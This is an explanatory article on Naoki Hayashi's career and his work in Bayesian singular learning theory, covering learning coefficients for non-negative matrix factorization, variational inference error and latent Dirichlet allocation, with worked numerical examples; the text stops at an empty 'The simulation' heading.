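# Naoki Hayashi: career and research in Bayesian learning theory

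## Who is Naoki Hayashi, and what does his research measure?

Naoki Hayashi (林直輝) is a Japanese statistician who works on Bayesian learning theory, the mathematics of how fast a Bayesian model's predictions improve as data accumulate. He studied under Sumio Watanabe at Tokyo Institute of Technology and has done most of his research while working in industry, most recently at Toyota Central R&D Labs. Analysts often restrict a model's parameters so that people can interpret them, for example by ruling out negative values, and nearly all of Hayashi's theoretical work concerns how such restrictions affect prediction error.

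Hayashi (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory of Interpretable Parameter Restriction*, illustrates the question with a shop that wants to predict whether a customer will buy a product. The inputs are television commercials, direct mail, the product's rating and its number of reviews. A fitted regression will sometimes give one of these a negative coefficient, even though one would expect them all to help sales, or at least not to hurt them. The contributions then partly cancel, which makes it hard to tell how much each input contributes. Ruling out negative coefficients fixes that but may make the predictions less accurate. Hayashi would like the statistician to be able to tell the client how much accuracy would be lost, and how many more observations would make up the loss.

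### From Watanabe's laboratory to industry

Hayashi began working under Watanabe as a master's student in 2016. His dissertation and papers do not cover his undergraduate years. In November 2016 he spoke at a workshop in Kyoto. In December, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (Hayashi and Watanabe, 2016) gave the first theoretical bound on the error of a Bayesian method that writes a matrix as the product of two matrices without negative entries.

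Hayashi then took a job at NTT DATA Mathematical Systems in Tokyo. In the profile attached to his slides, he describes himself as a private-sector researcher who specialised in the theory of Bayesian machine learning, became a data scientist, and later took a doctorate in his old field. In his doctoral dissertation, *Statistical Learning Theory of Parameter-Restricted Singular Models* (2021), he thanks Watanabe for advising him even while his job kept him from being a member of the laboratory, but he doesn't say what year he started the job or returned. *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2020) lists two addresses for him, the company's Simulation & Mining Division and the university's Department of Mathematical and Computing Science, so by then he was working at the company and studying at the university.

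Hayashi submitted a first version of his doctoral thesis on 17 February 2021. He had a preliminary examination on 22 February, defended the thesis publicly on 29 March and submitted the final text on 20 May. The university awarded him a Doctor of Science on 30 June. Watanabe was chief examiner, and the other examiners were Takafumi Kanamori, Misako Takayasu, Makoto Yamashita and Hanna Sumita.

After that, only the affiliations on his papers show when he moved. *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023), dated 16 March 2023, lists both researchers at the Tokyo Research Center of Aisin Corporation, a car parts maker, so he had left NTT DATA within the preceding two years. He was still at Aisin in March 2024, when Hayashi and Sawada (2024) followed up that work in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial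 Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*. By 27 May 2025, the date of a conference talk by Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), he had moved to Toyota Central R&D Labs. The listing for *Singular Learning Theory and Related Topics*, a Kyushu University workshop planned for 20 November 2026, still gives him as a researcher there and names him as the workshop's principal investigator.

### The people behind the dissertation

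In his dissertation's acknowledgements, Hayashi thanks Watanabe for teaching him statistical learning theory and the algebraic geometry it needs. Watanabe created singular learning theory, the framework in which Hayashi works. Hayashi also thanks him for career advice and for paying some travel and publication costs out of a research grant; NTT DATA Mathematical Systems covered others. Watanabe is now professor emeritus at Institute of Science Tokyo, the successor to Tokyo Institute of Technology, and a visiting senior researcher at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute.

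Miki Aoyagi of Nihon University taught Hayashi about a family of singularities that occurs in mixture models and neural networks. In 2005, she and Watanabe found the exact error rate for matrix factorization without sign restrictions, and Hayashi compares his restricted models with this result.

Mathias Drton of the Technical University of Munich answered questions about sBIC, a model selection criterion he had devised with Martyn Plummer. In 2017 Hayashi and Fumito Nakamura, a member of Watanabe's group, tested sBIC on Gaussian mixtures. They found a case where it selected the wrong model with the usual maximum likelihood estimates but the right one with estimates from variational inference, a fast way to approximate the posterior. Hayashi cites private communication with Drton and Nakamura for a numerical fix, dividing every model's likelihood by the largest one so that the computer does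 not round tiny numbers to zero.

Masahiro Kohjima, also of Watanabe's group, had worked out how variational inference behaves in non-negative matrix factorization. Hayashi studied the exact Bayesian version of the same model and, by comparing the two results, bounded the error of the variational approximation.

The dissertation is in English and draws on five peer-reviewed papers, three on non-negative matrix factorization and two on latent Dirichlet allocation, a model that finds topics in documents. The appendix, where Hayashi recorded the examiners' questions and his answers, may be the most useful part for an outsider.

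### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of its parameters w. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite; otherwise, the model is singular. The condition on the matrix means, roughly, that any small change in the parameters detectably changes the distribution of the data. With enough data, the posterior distribution of a regular model looks like a bell curve around a single point.

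A singular model can be as simple as y = abx + noise, with two parameters a and b. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) give exactly the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the true slope is zero, every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct. These pairs form two crossing lines, a shape that no bell curve fits. Neural networks similarly multiply layers of weights, and matrix factorizations and topic models multiply matrices.

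Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, uses the word slightly differently, calling a true distribution regular or singular *for* a given model depending on whether there is one best parameter and whether the loss curves upward in every direction around it. This matters because the error rate depends on the true distribution as well as the model.

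### Generalization error and free energy

Bayesian prediction does not pick one parameter. It averages the model over the whole posterior, and the average is called the predictive distribution, p*(x). The Bayesian generalization error after n observations, G_n, measures how far this prediction is from the truth, q(x), by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

G_n = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p*(x)] dx

It is zero when the prediction matches the truth and positive otherwise.

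The other quantity is the free energy, F_n = −log Z_n, where Z_n is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset under the model after averaging over the prior φ(w). Hayashi notes that statisticians minimise generalization loss to predict well and free energy to discover structure, and that the two goals can lead to different models.

The two quantities are closely related, though. The predictive probability of the next observation is Z_{n+1}/Z_n. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

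E[G_n] + S = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n]

where S is the entropy of the true distribution. So the generalization error is what one more observation adds to the free energy, beyond the unavoidable S.

Watanabe proved that, under some technical conditions, both quantities depend on the same number λ, the learning coefficient:

E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n)

F_n = nS_n + λ log n + smaller terms

where S_n is the entropy as estimated from the sample. For a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2, which is the classical result. For a singular model λ can be much smaller. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, and Hayashi prefers that name in the dissertation so that nobody confuses it with the learning rate of gradient descent.

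The formulas above assume that the model can represent the truth exactly, which real models rarely do. Hayashi replies that Watanabe's theory also covers models that can't, and that λ is still the controlling quantity. He adds that an analyst who keeps enlarging a model until it stops underfitting will eventually be comparing models that look too big for the sample, which is the situation the theorem describes.

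### Where the learning coefficient comes from

Write K(w) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model with parameter w, so that K(w) = 0 at every correct parameter. Let V(t) be the prior probability of the region where K(w) < t, in other words the volume of nearly correct parameters. Then

λ = lim log V(t) / log t as t → 0

so V(t) shrinks roughly like t^λ. A small λ means that a lot of the parameter space is nearly correct.

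A rough argument shows why this volume controls the error. With n observations, the data cannot reliably rule out parameters with K(w) below about 1/n. The ratio of the marginal likelihood to the likelihood under the true distribution is therefore about V(1/n), or n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is about λ log n. One more observation adds λ log(n+1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n. The full proof must also control random fluctuations in the data, which is much harder near a singularity.

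In practice, theorists usually calculate λ from a zeta function:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

The integral converges when the real part of z is positive, and the function extends to the whole complex plane except for some poles, points where it blows up. All the poles are negative rational numbers. The largest is −λ, and its order is called the multiplicity, m. This pole is linked to volume because if V(t) behaves like t^λ, the integral contains a piece like ∫ t^(z+λ−1) dt from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(z+λ) and blows up at z = −λ.

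The model y = abx + noise makes a good test. If the true slope is zero, K(a, b) is a²b² times a constant, and constants do not affect λ. With a uniform prior on the unit square,

ζ(z) = ∫∫ a^(2z) b^(2z) da db = 1/(2z+1)²

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Hayashi works the one-variable version, which gives 1/(2z+1), and the second variable just squares it. The only pole is at z = −1/2 and has order two. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1.

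The volume gives the same answer. The part of the square where a²b² < t has area V(t) = √t · (1 + ½ log(1/t)), which is 5.6% of the square at t = 0.0001. For the regular case K = a² + b², the region is a quarter-disc covering about 0.008%, some 700 times less. Because of the logarithm, log V(t)/log t approaches 0.5 slowly. It is only 0.31 at t = 0.0001 and 0.37 at t = 0.00000001.

The multiplicity m also affects the expected error, which is more fully approximated by E[G_n] ≈ λ/n − (m−1)/(n log n). In the example with n = 1,000, the first term is 0.0005 and the correction reduces the error to about 0.00036, compared with 0.001 for the regular model. These results hold only for Bayesian averaging. In a singular model, prediction from a single maximum likelihood estimate has an error coefficient above d/2.

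Most models do not split into separate variables this neatly. Even K = a² + b² needs a change of coordinates. Setting a = u and b = uv turns K into u²(1 + v²) and introduces a factor |u|. The integral of u^(2z+1) then has its pole at z = −1, so λ = 1. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable coordinates always exist, but it gives no standard method for finding them in a given statistical model, so each new model tends to need its own proof. People often settle for an upper bound on λ by replacing K with a larger function that is easier to handle. A bound above d/2 is not useful, because λ is already at most d/2 when the prior is positive and bounded at the correct parameters.

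### What a restriction can do

Suppose the shop's commercials and mailings always go out together, so that sales depend only on the sum of their coefficients, a + b. Suppose also that neither has any effect, so K is proportional to (a + b)². If the coefficients can be negative, every pair with b = −a is correct, and λ = 1/2. Requiring them to be non-negative leaves (0, 0) as the only correct pair. Then (a + b)² lies between a² + b² and twice that, so λ = 1, which doubles the leading term of the error.

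The non-negativity constraint does not always raise λ. If the true sum is 1, the non-negative model still has a line segment of correct answers, and λ stays at 1/2. The increase in this toy case comes from the true value being on the boundary of the allowed region.

One of the examiners doubted that restrictions could increase the error, since a constraint might well push the estimate towards a good region. Hayashi answered that non-negativity shrinks the parameter space without lowering its dimension, and so removes regions that favour generalization. More generally, when the model and the truth are fixed, taking prior weight away can raise λ or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. But a restriction that also removes dimensions, such as requiring a set of proportions to sum to one, can reduce λ, as it does in topic models.

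### What a known learning coefficient is good for

Another question at the defence was how this work helps someone analyse real data. Hayashi put model selection first. The usual Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises a model by (d/2) log n for its parameters, which is too much if the model is singular. In the a²b² example with n = 1,000, the BIC penalty is 6.9, while the theoretical penalty, λ log n − (m−1) log log n, is about 1.5. Ignoring constant terms, that gap amounts to a factor of roughly 200 in the marginal likelihood.

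Drton and Plummer's sBIC uses the theoretical penalty, but λ depends on the unknown truth. sBIC therefore needs a table of the values λ would take for each candidate model if that model, or any smaller one, were the truth. Where exact values are missing, it can use upper bounds. It then works upwards from the smallest model, solving a quadratic equation at each step to weigh the possible truths. In experiments that Hayashi cites, sBIC chose the right model more often than WBIC, Watanabe's estimate of the free energy, which does not need λ.

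He also mentioned exchange Monte Carlo, which samples from difficult posteriors by running copies of a sampler at several temperatures and letting them swap states so that none gets stuck. Kenji Nagata and Watanabe showed in 2008 how the swap rate depends on λ, which helps in choosing the temperatures.

A known λ can also help detect a faulty sampler. Toru Imai found a way to estimate λ from posterior samples, using the variance of the log likelihood at a raised temperature. If the estimate is far from the theoretical value, something is probably wrong with the sampling. The check is fairly imprecise on a single dataset because the estimate's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand observations to a million cuts it by about 30%. Averaging over many simulated datasets helps but takes more computing time.

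The last use is planning how much data to collect. To get the expected error below ε, one needs roughly n > λ/ε observations. With ε = 0.001, the shop in the toy example needs about 500 observations if it allows negative coefficients and about 1,000 if it does not. The rule keeps only the leading term and assumes a model of fixed size. When asked, Hayashi said the theory could not at present handle a model that grows in proportion to the data. The planner also has to assume something about the truth to know λ, though an upper bound on λ is often enough, since it errs towards collecting too much data.

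## How does banning negative entries affect prediction error in matrix factorization?

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a data matrix by the product of two smaller matrices that have no negative entries. Suppose a shop makes a table each month of how many units its regular customers buy, with a row for each of M products and a column for each of N customers. An analyst can model the expected counts as UV, where U is an M × H matrix and V is an H × N matrix. Each of the H components is a buying pattern. A column of U shows which products belong to the pattern, and the matching row of V shows how strongly each customer follows it. Because no entry is negative, the patterns add up without cancelling, so people can interpret each one separately.

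In Hayashi's theory, each month's table is a single observation, and n is the number of tables. The true mean is a fixed matrix U0V0 with inner dimension H0, and the counts scatter around it. Hayashi and Watanabe showed that with normal, Poisson or exponential noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays within constant multiples of ‖UV − U0V0‖², the squared differences summed over all cells. All three therefore give the same learning coefficient λ, which sets the leading error term λ/n. Many people use NMF on one table, where a theory about large n has limited relevance. Hayashi replies that purchase data often arrive daily or monthly, or from several places.

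### Why the unrestricted formula does not carry over

Aoyagi and Watanabe's 2005 result covers factors that may contain negative entries. If the true matrix has ordinary rank r, the learning coefficient is

- (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 if M + r > N + H
- (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 if N + r > M + H
- MN/2 if H + r > M + N
- {2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²}/8 otherwise, plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd.

Their proof changes the basis so that part of the true matrix becomes an identity matrix. This usually introduces negative numbers, which NMF forbids. The formula also depends on r, but the number of components NMF needs is the non-negative rank, which can be larger.

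The standard example is the 4×4 matrix with rows (1,1,0,0), (1,0,1,0), (0,1,0,1) and (0,0,1,1). The first and last rows have the same sum as the middle two, so the rank is 3, but no three non-negative components can produce the matrix. The ones in row 1 column 1, row 2 column 3, row 3 column 2 and row 4 column 4 each need their own component. A component that was positive at two of these places would also be positive at the other two corners of the rectangle they span, and at least one of those corners holds a zero. Joel Cohen and Uriel Rothblum proved that the rank and the non-negative rank are equal whenever the rank is at most 2 or the matrix has at most three rows or three columns, so there is no smaller example.

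The unrestricted value is still useful as a lower bound, since removing parameters cannot lower λ if the prior is bounded.

### The smallest case: a true matrix of zeros

When M = N = H = 2 and the true matrix is zero, λ is 2 with the ban and 3/2 without it, so the ban raises the leading term of the prediction error by a third. A regular model with the same number of parameters would have a λ of 4, half its parameter count.

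Each cell of UV is a sum of two products, one from each component, and these products can cancel if negative entries are allowed. For example, if both rows of U are (1,1) and the rows of V are (1,1) and (−1,−1), then UV is zero although neither factor contains a zero. The correct parameters form a five-dimensional surface in an eight-dimensional space, which leaves three directions in which the fit gets worse. Each of these contributes 1/2 to λ.

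Without negative entries, the terms in the product UV cannot cancel, so UV is zero only if either the column of U or the row of V is zero for each component. This takes two equations per component, four in all, which gives λ = 2.

Hayashi and Watanabe made this rigorous, as in the example of commercials and mailings, by bounding the square of a sum between multiples of the sum of squares. This let them replace the squared error with a sum of separate terms, one per component, without changing λ. The terms share no variables, so their learning coefficients add up, and each is the smaller of M/2 and N/2. For a true matrix of zeros of any size, this gives λ = H min(M, N)/2. If M > N + H, the ban does not raise λ in this case, because the unrestricted formula also gives HN/2.

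### Three upper bounds in ten years

For a true matrix that is not zero, Hayashi has mostly been able to derive only upper bounds. Hayashi and Watanabe presented one in a November 2016 poster, *A real log canonical threshold of nonnegative matrix factorization*. They checked the bound by simulation in *Experimental Analysis of Real Log Canonical Threshold in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2017), then published the full paper in Neurocomputing later that year.

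The proof splits the model's H components into H0 that are matched with the true ones and H − H0 that are surplus. The error in a cell is then a sum of one error per component. The square of a sum is at most a constant times the sum of the squares, so Hayashi and Watanabe could replace the squared error with a larger function in which every component has its own separate term. That gives an upper bound on λ, to which each component contributes separately:

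- A matched component has M + N entries. Multiplying its column by a number p and dividing its row by p changes nothing, so M + N − 1 directions matter and the contribution is (M + N − 1)/2.
- A surplus component has to vanish, so it contributes min(M, N)/2, as in the case of the zero matrix.

This overestimates λ because errors in different components can in fact offset each other, and the larger function does not allow for that.

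Hayashi and Watanabe presented a tighter bound at the IEEE SSCI conference in Honolulu in November 2017, and Hayashi shared the code for its experiment through MathWorks. This time they analyzed the matched components in pairs. For any invertible 2×2 matrix P, replacing U with UP and V with P⁻¹V leaves the product unchanged. If all the entries are strictly positive, they stay positive when P is close enough to the identity. Each pair therefore has four free directions, compared with two when the components are treated separately, and this lowers the bound on λ by 1 per pair.

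The obvious next step is to take all H0 matched components together, which should give H0² free directions. Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki (2026), in *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference*, proved the bound that this count suggests:

λ ≤ {(H − H0) min(M, N) + H0(M + N − H0)}/2

The new bound applies when the true matrix has a factorization with H0 components and strictly positive entries, inside the allowed parameter region. The region must be bounded, and the prior must be smooth, positive and bounded at the correct parameters. The new bound equals the SSCI bound for H0 = 1 or 2. From H0 = 3 on it is lower, by 2 at H0 = 3, 4 at H0 = 4 and 40 at H0 = 10.

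Here is how the results compare for a 6×5 matrix whose rank and non-negative rank are both 4, if the analyst uses five components (M = 6, N = 5, H = 5, H0 = r = 4):

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Half the number of parameters | H(M + N)/2 | 27.5 |
| Neurocomputing bound, 2017 | {(H − H0) min(M, N) + H0(M + N − 1)}/2 | 22.5 |
| SSCI bound, 2017 | {(H − H0) min(M, N) + H0(M + N − 2) + δ}/2, with δ = 1 if H0 is odd and 0 if even | 20.5 |
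| 2026 bound | {(H − H0) min(M, N) + H0(M + N − H0)}/2 | 16.5 |
| Unrestricted value (lower bound) | Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula | 14.5 |

So λ is between 14.5 and 16.5. An expected error below 0.01 requires roughly 1,450 to 1,650 tables. With the Neurocomputing bound alone, the upper end would be 2,250.

The remaining gap of 2 comes from the surplus component, which adds 2.5 to the 2026 bound but only 0.5 to the unrestricted value. The 2.5 is probably too high because it is based on the assumption that the fifth component has to vanish on its own. That component could also be slightly positive while the other four shrink a little to compensate. Where every entry is strictly positive, the ban on negative entries does not restrict small changes.

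### How the 2026 proof works

Start from a correct factorization (U0, V0) with H = H0 and change both factors slightly, by ΔU and ΔV. The product changes by

ΔU V0 + U0 ΔV + ΔU ΔV

The first two terms are linear in the changes. If U0 has rank a and V0 has rank b, then in suitable coordinates these terms can change every cell of the product independently, except those in the lower-right block of M − a rows and N − b columns. The R = MN − (M − a)(N − b) cells outside that block each add 1/2 to λ.

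Hayashi and colleagues then showed that, once all the other cells are correct, what remains in the corner is a product XY of two smaller matrices with inner dimension c = H0 − a − b + r. The entries of X and Y measure small deviations from positive numbers, so they can have either sign, and Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula applies to them with a true matrix of zeros. The learning coefficient near this factorization is R/2 plus the value from that formula, and the λ of the whole model is the smallest of these coefficients over all correct factorizations. For H > H0, the paper adds the surplus components using the same inequality as in 2017.

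The corner matters only when both factors have rank below H0. In that case, some choices of P leave both factors unchanged, so counting H0² free directions gives too many.

If H0 equals the ordinary rank r, both factors must have full rank H0. Then c = 0, nothing is left in the corner, and

λ = H0(M + N − H0)/2

exactly. This is also the unrestricted value, so when the model has the right number of components and the two ranks agree, banning negative entries does not change the leading error at all. For a 5×5 matrix with H = H0 = r = 5, the exact value is 12.5, while the Neurocomputing bound was 22.5. The zero matrix behaves differently because all of its non-negative factorizations lie on the edge of the allowed region.

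The paper includes a declaration that its authors used ChatGPT while developing some of the proofs, mainly to explore possible lines of argument.

### What happened to the 2017 conjecture

In the SSCI paper, Hayashi and Watanabe conjectured that λ equals the unrestricted value if H0 = r and is strictly larger if H0 > r. The claim of equality has to exclude the zero matrix, for which H0 = r = 0 and the two values can differ.

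The 2026 paper proves the first half for H = H0 = r. It is still a conjecture when there are surplus components. If the conjecture is true, λ would be 14.5 in the 6×5 example.

The second half is false in some cases. Take a 4×4 matrix with rank 3 and non-negative rank 4, and a model with H = 4. The original example of such a matrix contains zeros, so it has no strictly positive factorization, but adding a small enough constant to every cell gives it one without changing either rank. The 2026 bound is then 4 × (4 + 4 − 4)/2 = 8. The unrestricted formula, with M + N + H + r = 15, also gives (112 − 49 + 1)/8 = 8. Since λ lies between these two values, it is exactly 8, even though the non-negative rank is larger than the rank.

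Hayashi and colleagues also worked out when equality holds for H = H0 > r. This depends on the ranks of the two factors, U0 and V0, at the factorization where λ is smallest. If M and N differ by at most H − r, equality requires the rank of U0 to exceed r by at most (H − r + M − N)/2 and the rank of V0 by at most (H − r + N − M)/2, with both bounds rounded up. If M exceeds N by more than H − r, V0 must have rank r, and if N exceeds M by more than H − r, U0 must have rank r. If the ranks don't meet the condition for the matrix's shape, λ is strictly larger, as conjectured.

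### The error of variational inference

Sampling from the posterior of an NMF model is slow, so many analysts use variational inference, which approximates the posterior by treating U and V as independent. The variational free energy is at least as large as the true free energy, and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one.

In 2017 Masahiro Kohjima and Watanabe calculated the variational free energy for Poisson data with gamma priors. A gamma prior has a shape parameter, here φ_U for the entries of U and φ_V for those of V. Below 1 it concentrates the prior near zero, and above 1 it pushes the density at zero down to nothing. They found that the variational free energy grows with λ_vb log n, where

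λ_vb = (H − H0)(Mφ_U + Nφ_V) + H0(M + N)/2 if Mφ_U + Nφ_V < (M + N)/2

λ_vb = H(M + N)/2 otherwise

The second value is half the number of parameters, the same as for a regular model.

Hayashi extended his upper bound on λ to gamma priors and subtracted it from λ_vb. The difference, multiplied by log n, is a lower bound on the approximation error. He published this result in Neural Networks in 2020 and tightened it in his dissertation, and the 2026 bound tightens it again. For the 6×5 example with both shape parameters equal to 1, λ_vb is 27.5. Ignoring terms that do not grow with n, the approximation error is at least 7 log n by the dissertation's bound and 11 log n by the 2026 bound, so it grows as data accumulate.

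This does not show how much worse the predictions are, because the variational prediction error is not λ_vb/n, and in most models nobody has worked it out. Hayashi counts this as an argument for Gibbs sampling, which draws from the true posterior. His bounds for Gibbs sampling cover both free energy and prediction error. He also suggests subtracting the lower bound from the variational free energy to better estimate the true free energy when choosing H. That requires a value for H0, so he would try the possible values in turn, as sBIC does.

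The two methods also respond differently to the prior. The formula for λ_vb changes where Mφ_U + Nφ_V = (M + N)/2. With a gamma prior, the Bayesian bound contains min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V) in place of min(M, N), so it changes where Mφ_U = Nφ_V. Hayashi calls these lines phase transitions. They are second-order because the coefficient is continuous across them but has a kink. For a square matrix, the lines are φ_U + φ_V = 1 and φ_U = φ_V, which cross at right angles. Kohjima and Watanabe's line, the first, comes from an exact formula, while Hayashi's comes from an upper bound that he has shown to be exact along the line only for a true matrix of zeros.

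An examiner at the defence asked what this meant for someone analysing real data. Hayashi replied that variational inference is faster than sampling, but is as accurate only if the parameters really are independent. He recommended Markov chain Monte Carlo for anyone who wants the actual posterior, and variational inference for those who care more about speed.

### The numerical check

Hayashi tested the bound for gamma priors by simulation, with M = N = 4, H = 2 and H0 = 1. For each setting he generated 20 datasets, ran a Gibbs sampler on each and estimated λ by adding the measured generalization error to the error estimated by WAIC. Random fluctuations in the two largely cancel, so a few datasets are enough. With 1,000 matrices per dataset he got:

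| φ_U = φ_V | λ_vb | Upper bound on λ | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 3.73 ± 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.15 ± 0.08 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.54 ± 0.06 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.79 ± 0.05 |

All the estimates are below the upper bound, and Hayashi concludes that they are consistent with the theorem. For a shape parameter of 2, the bound is too high by about 2.7. The 2026 paper does not tighten it, since its bound is the same for H0 = 1.

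When the prior is bounded, as it is for shape parameters of 1 and 2, λ must be at least 5, the value the unrestricted formula gives for this case. But the estimates for those shape parameters are 4.54 and 4.79. Perhaps 1,000 matrices are too few for the leading term to dominate, or the sampler missed part of the posterior. Either way, the simulation is weak evidence about the exact value of λ.

Hayashi also noticed that the estimates vary most at 0.5, and advises against choosing a prior near a phase transition. But all four settings have φ_U = φ_V, so they all lie on the Bayesian transition line. The setting at 0.5 differs only in that it also lies on the variational line, and a Gibbs sampler does not use the variational approximation. With only 20 datasets per setting, the extra spread may well be due to chance.

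## What is the exact learning coefficient of a topic model?

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a statistical model that finds topics in a collection of documents. David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan devised it for text in 2003, and researchers have since applied it to images, market research and geology. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document mixes the topics in its own proportions.

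LDA ignores word order. In Hayashi's example, the model treats "I think that that that that that boy wrote is wrong" as a bag of eleven words, five of them "that". Each occurrence of a word is one observation, so n is the total number of words in all the documents. M is the number of different words in the vocabulary, N is the number of documents and H is the number of topics.

Suppose a collection consists of a match report and an election report, and the vocabulary has only three words. A model with two topics might look like this:

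| Word | Sport topic | Politics topic | Match report (80% sport, 20% politics) | Election report (20% sport, 80% politics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| vote | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| win | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The topic columns form an M × H matrix A, the percentages form an H × N matrix B, and the last two columns are their product AB. For example, the probability of "goal" in the match report is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. No entry is negative and every column sums to one.

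The documents do not determine the topics. A sport topic of (0.7, 0, 0.3) and a politics topic of (0, 0.7, 0.3) give the same word probabilities if the match report is 5/7 sport and the election report is 2/7 sport. In general, either topic can move along the line through both if the percentages are adjusted to compensate. LDA is therefore singular even when it has the right number of topics.

### The link to matrix factorization

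Stochastic matrix factorization represents a matrix as a product AB of this kind, where the entries in each column are non-negative and sum to one. Christopher Adams, who devised it, proved that the factorization is unique under two further assumptions that he called natural. Hayashi doubts that they are mathematically natural and does not use them.

In a 2020 article in SN Computer Science, Hayashi and Watanabe proved that LDA and stochastic matrix factorization have the same learning coefficient λ. The error in LDA is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted word distributions, averaged over the documents. In stochastic matrix factorization, the error is ‖AB − A0B0‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of AB and those of the true matrix A0B0.

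Ken Matsuda and Watanabe had shown in 2003 that the divergence between two such distributions lies between constant multiples of the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities. For example, if two words each have a true probability of 0.5 and the model predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.0204 and the sum is 0.02. Hayashi and Watanabe applied this result to each document in turn. Constant multiples do not affect λ, so the two models have the same λ. The argument holds only if the true probabilities in A0 and B0 are strictly between 0 and 1.

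The same article gave exact values of λ in special cases and an upper bound, which Hayashi and Watanabe derived from inequalities, as they had for NMF. Hayashi then found the exact value in general in a single-author paper, which he posted in August 2020 and published in Neural Networks in 2021. He remarks there that, of the singular models theorists had analyzed, only unrestricted matrix factorization had a known exact value in every case.

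### The exact value

The result is

λ = λ_MF(M, N, H, r) − N/2

where λ_MF is Aoyagi and Watanabe's coefficient for unrestricted factorization and r is the ordinary rank of A0B0. The formula in the paper has r + 1 in place of r, because Hayashi subtracts the first document's column from the others before taking the rank, which lowers it by one. In the example above, the true matrix has rank 2, and the subtraction leaves the single column (−0.3, 0.3, 0), which has rank 1.

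Suppose there are ten words and five documents, the model has three topics, and the true matrix has rank 2 (M = 10, N = 5, H = 3, r = 2). Since M + r > N + H, the unrestricted value is (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 = (15 − 6 + 20)/2 = 14.5. Subtracting N/2 = 2.5 gives λ = 12.

The model has (M − 1)H + (H − 1)N = 37 free parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 18.5. Getting the expected error below 0.01 takes about 1,200 words, compared with 1,850 for the regular model.

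The difference also matters for choosing the number of topics. With 1,000 words, BIC favors a third topic only if it raises the maximum log likelihood by more than 48. If the true model has two topics, adding a third increases λ by only 1.5, which corresponds to a penalty of about 10. BIC therefore tends to select too few topics, and Hayashi recommends sBIC instead. WBIC is awkward for LDA because it requires samples from the posterior at a raised temperature, which are difficult to produce with the usual Gibbs sampler.

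### How the proof works

The word probabilities in a document sum to one, so a model that gets M − 1 of them right must get the last one right too. Hayashi could therefore drop the last row. The topic shares also sum to one, which let him write the prediction for document j as the last topic plus a correction for each of the others:

a_H + Σ b_kj (a_k − a_H), summed over k = 1, ..., H − 1

Here a_k is topic k's column of word probabilities and b_kj is its share of document j.

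He then replaced the last topic with new coordinates, the M − 1 errors in the first document. These can vary independently, so each contributes 1/2 to λ. For every other document, he looked at how its error differs from the first one's. The last topic cancels out, which leaves

Σ (a_k − a_H)(b_kj − b_k1)

minus its true value. This is a product of an (M − 1) × (H − 1) matrix and an (H − 1) × (N − 1) matrix. Their entries are differences, so they can have either sign, and Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula applies:

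λ = (M − 1)/2 + λ_MF(M − 1, N − 1, H − 1, r − 1)

In the worked example this is 4.5 + 7.5 = 12. A little algebra turns it into the shorter formula with N/2.

Although the differences can be negative, the original entries must stay between 0 and 1. The step still works if some correct solution lies strictly inside those limits and has the unrestricted λ. When the model has surplus topics, copying a true topic and splitting its share between the copies gives such a solution.

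This requires H0, the true number of topics, to equal r. The paper ensures that by assuming A0 and B0 have full rank. In the dissertation, Hayashi requires only that H0 be as small as possible, which also allows matrices whose non-negative rank is larger than r. For NMF, Hayashi and colleagues have since shown that requiring non-negative entries can raise λ for such matrices, so the LDA formula may give too low a value for some of them.

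Hayashi interprets the N/2 as the effect of the N column sums of AB, which the model no longer has to learn. He warns that counting dimensions does not prove the theorem, because the restriction removes N + H parameters but λ falls by only N/2. The other H parameters do not affect λ because they only fix the scale of each component, which does not change the product AB.

### Why λ levels off

In the worked example, each added topic raises half the parameter count by 7. Up to H = 8, each topic also raises λ by 1.5, and after that by less. λ reaches 22.5 at H = 12 and stays there, while half the parameter count is 81.5 at that point and keeps rising.

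The limit is (MN − N)/2. Five documents with ten possible words have 45 free word probabilities, nine per document. Once there are enough topics to adjust all 45 independently, another topic adds parameters without making new predictions possible. λ is then 45/2, the same as for a regular model that estimates each document's word frequencies separately.

### The simulation

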